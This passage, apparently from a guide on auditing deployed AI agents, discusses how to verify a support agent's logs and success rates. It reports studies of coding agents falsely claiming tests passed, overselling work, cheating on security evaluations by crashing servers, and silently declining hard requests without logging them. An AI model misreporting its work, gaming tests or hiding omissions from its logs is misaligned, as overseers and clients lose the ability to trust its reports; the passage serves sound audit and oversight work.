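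Real sessions are a better guide to everyday use. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.6% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its work, for example by falsely claiming that a test had passed. This share rose over time even as problems became less frequent overall. The rise was not significant within either editor-based or command-line sessions, so it may be partly explained by the growing use of command-line agents, which misreported more often. The figures also exclude false reports that developers did not notice.

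A 2026 analysis of 8,600 coding sessions used a stricter standard and found severe overselling in 1.8% of the public sessions, which came from the *SWE-chat* dataset. Overselling meant presenting work as more complete or better tested than the evidence supported, and a case was severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences. The 1.8% does not conflict with the 22.6%, because the first is a share of sessions and the second is a share of episodes that had already gone wrong. The two figures are not fully independent, since Tang and colleagues also used SWE-chat. The analysts did not try to measure laziness because it is hard to prove from a transcript that an agent neglected something, so transcripts are weak evidence of whether an agent avoids hard work.

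An agent can also record a success by cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how an AI tool searched old test transcripts for cheating. In one computer-security test, at least 4.8% of transcripts contained a success that the model obtained by crashing a server instead of exploiting the intended weakness. The figure was at least 0.3% in another security test, and at least 0.1% and 0.2% for two kinds of cheating on SWE-bench Verified. These figures cover cheating whether or not the agent disclosed it.

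An auditor who uses a language model to read transcripts should first test the model's accuracy. METR's *MALT* (2025) provides 10,919 labelled agent transcripts for this purpose.

Even rare false records can distort an audit if they are concentrated in one class. Suppose the support agent attempts all 1,000 requests and records 18 failures as successes. Its overall score rises by only 1.8 points. But if all 18 are hard requests, its recorded success rate in that class rises from 40% to 58%.

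### Which fields must come from outside the agent

A signed log does not solve this problem. Many such logs use a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it. The chain makes later changes to an entry visible, but it cannot reveal a request that the agent never logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes one such system, explicitly excludes completeness from the system's goals.

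Zhao proves a general version of this point. Suppose an agent's logs for two months are identical, but in the second month the agent also declined 30 hard requests and did not log them. An auditor who has only the logs must reach the same verdict for both months, and so cannot confirm that the agent attempted what it should have.

A second record can expose omissions from an agent's log. In *Hearsay* (2026), a separate process records every message between the agent's software and its model. Anything in that record but missing from the agent's log was omitted, and anything only in the log was invented or rewritten. Zhao reports that this method detected all 28 errors the researchers had inserted, while a hash chain over the agent's own log detected none.

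For the support agent, the ticket system can be the second record. Suppose the agent's log contains 70 hard requests, of which it attempted 63, or 90%, but the ticket system contains 100. Coverage is then between 63% and 93%, depending on how many of the other 30 the agent attempted. Zhao would call a claim of 90% coverage undecidable, and would have the auditor name the missing record instead of accusing the vendor of a violation.

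Six of the eight fields should therefore come from outside the agent. The request and its arrival time can come from the ticket system, the route from the routing software, and the version from the company's deployment records. The difficulty estimate comes from the auditor's fixed procedure, and the later outcome should come from the client or the final state of the company's records. The agent can write its own decision and reason code, but the company should check the decision against the actions its other systems recorded. The monthly review covers the reason codes.

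The agent must also be unable to change these records. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite.

### Who should run the audit

The vendor knows the agent best but benefits from a high score. The company that uses the agent can better run the daily and monthly checks, because it owns the tickets and employs the staff who receive the hand-offs. But it may also want a good result, for instance if a manager has promised savings. An outside auditor is most valuable when the vendor advertises the score or when payment depends on it.

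*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the work similarly. Developers build the logging system, and the organisations that deploy the agent configure it, protect the logs and watch for problems.

An outside auditor needs different access for each audit.

| Audit | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Coverage and attempt rates | Ticket and routing records, including work that staff handled |
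| Success at equal difficulty | Clients' first messages and later outcomes |
| Replay | The exact versions of the agent, in a copy of the company's systems |
| Planted cases | Test accounts, or an ordinary client's access for questions that change nothing |
| Outages and random routing | Routing and outage records, and permission to assign some requests at random |
| Tests of the metric | Control over the agent's instructions; for learned habits, the developer's help with training |

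An auditor with only a client's access can detect that an agent treats hard requests differently, but cannot calculate the agent's coverage. Full access carries a risk because, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes, a complete log may contain personal data and would be a valuable target for attackers. The auditor can reduce this risk by working inside the company's systems and exporting only totals.

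Zhao advises auditors to agree on the decision rule with the operator before examining any records. For the support agent, this means deciding which requests are eligible, how to classify their difficulty, what limit triggers an alarm and how to treat missing entries.

The law will help only a little with access. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging. According to Zhao, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 for a list of high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, but it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. Many customer-support agents will probably fall outside the high-risk category. A buyer should therefore write the auditor's access into the contract, including the right to test old versions after the vendor has replaced them.
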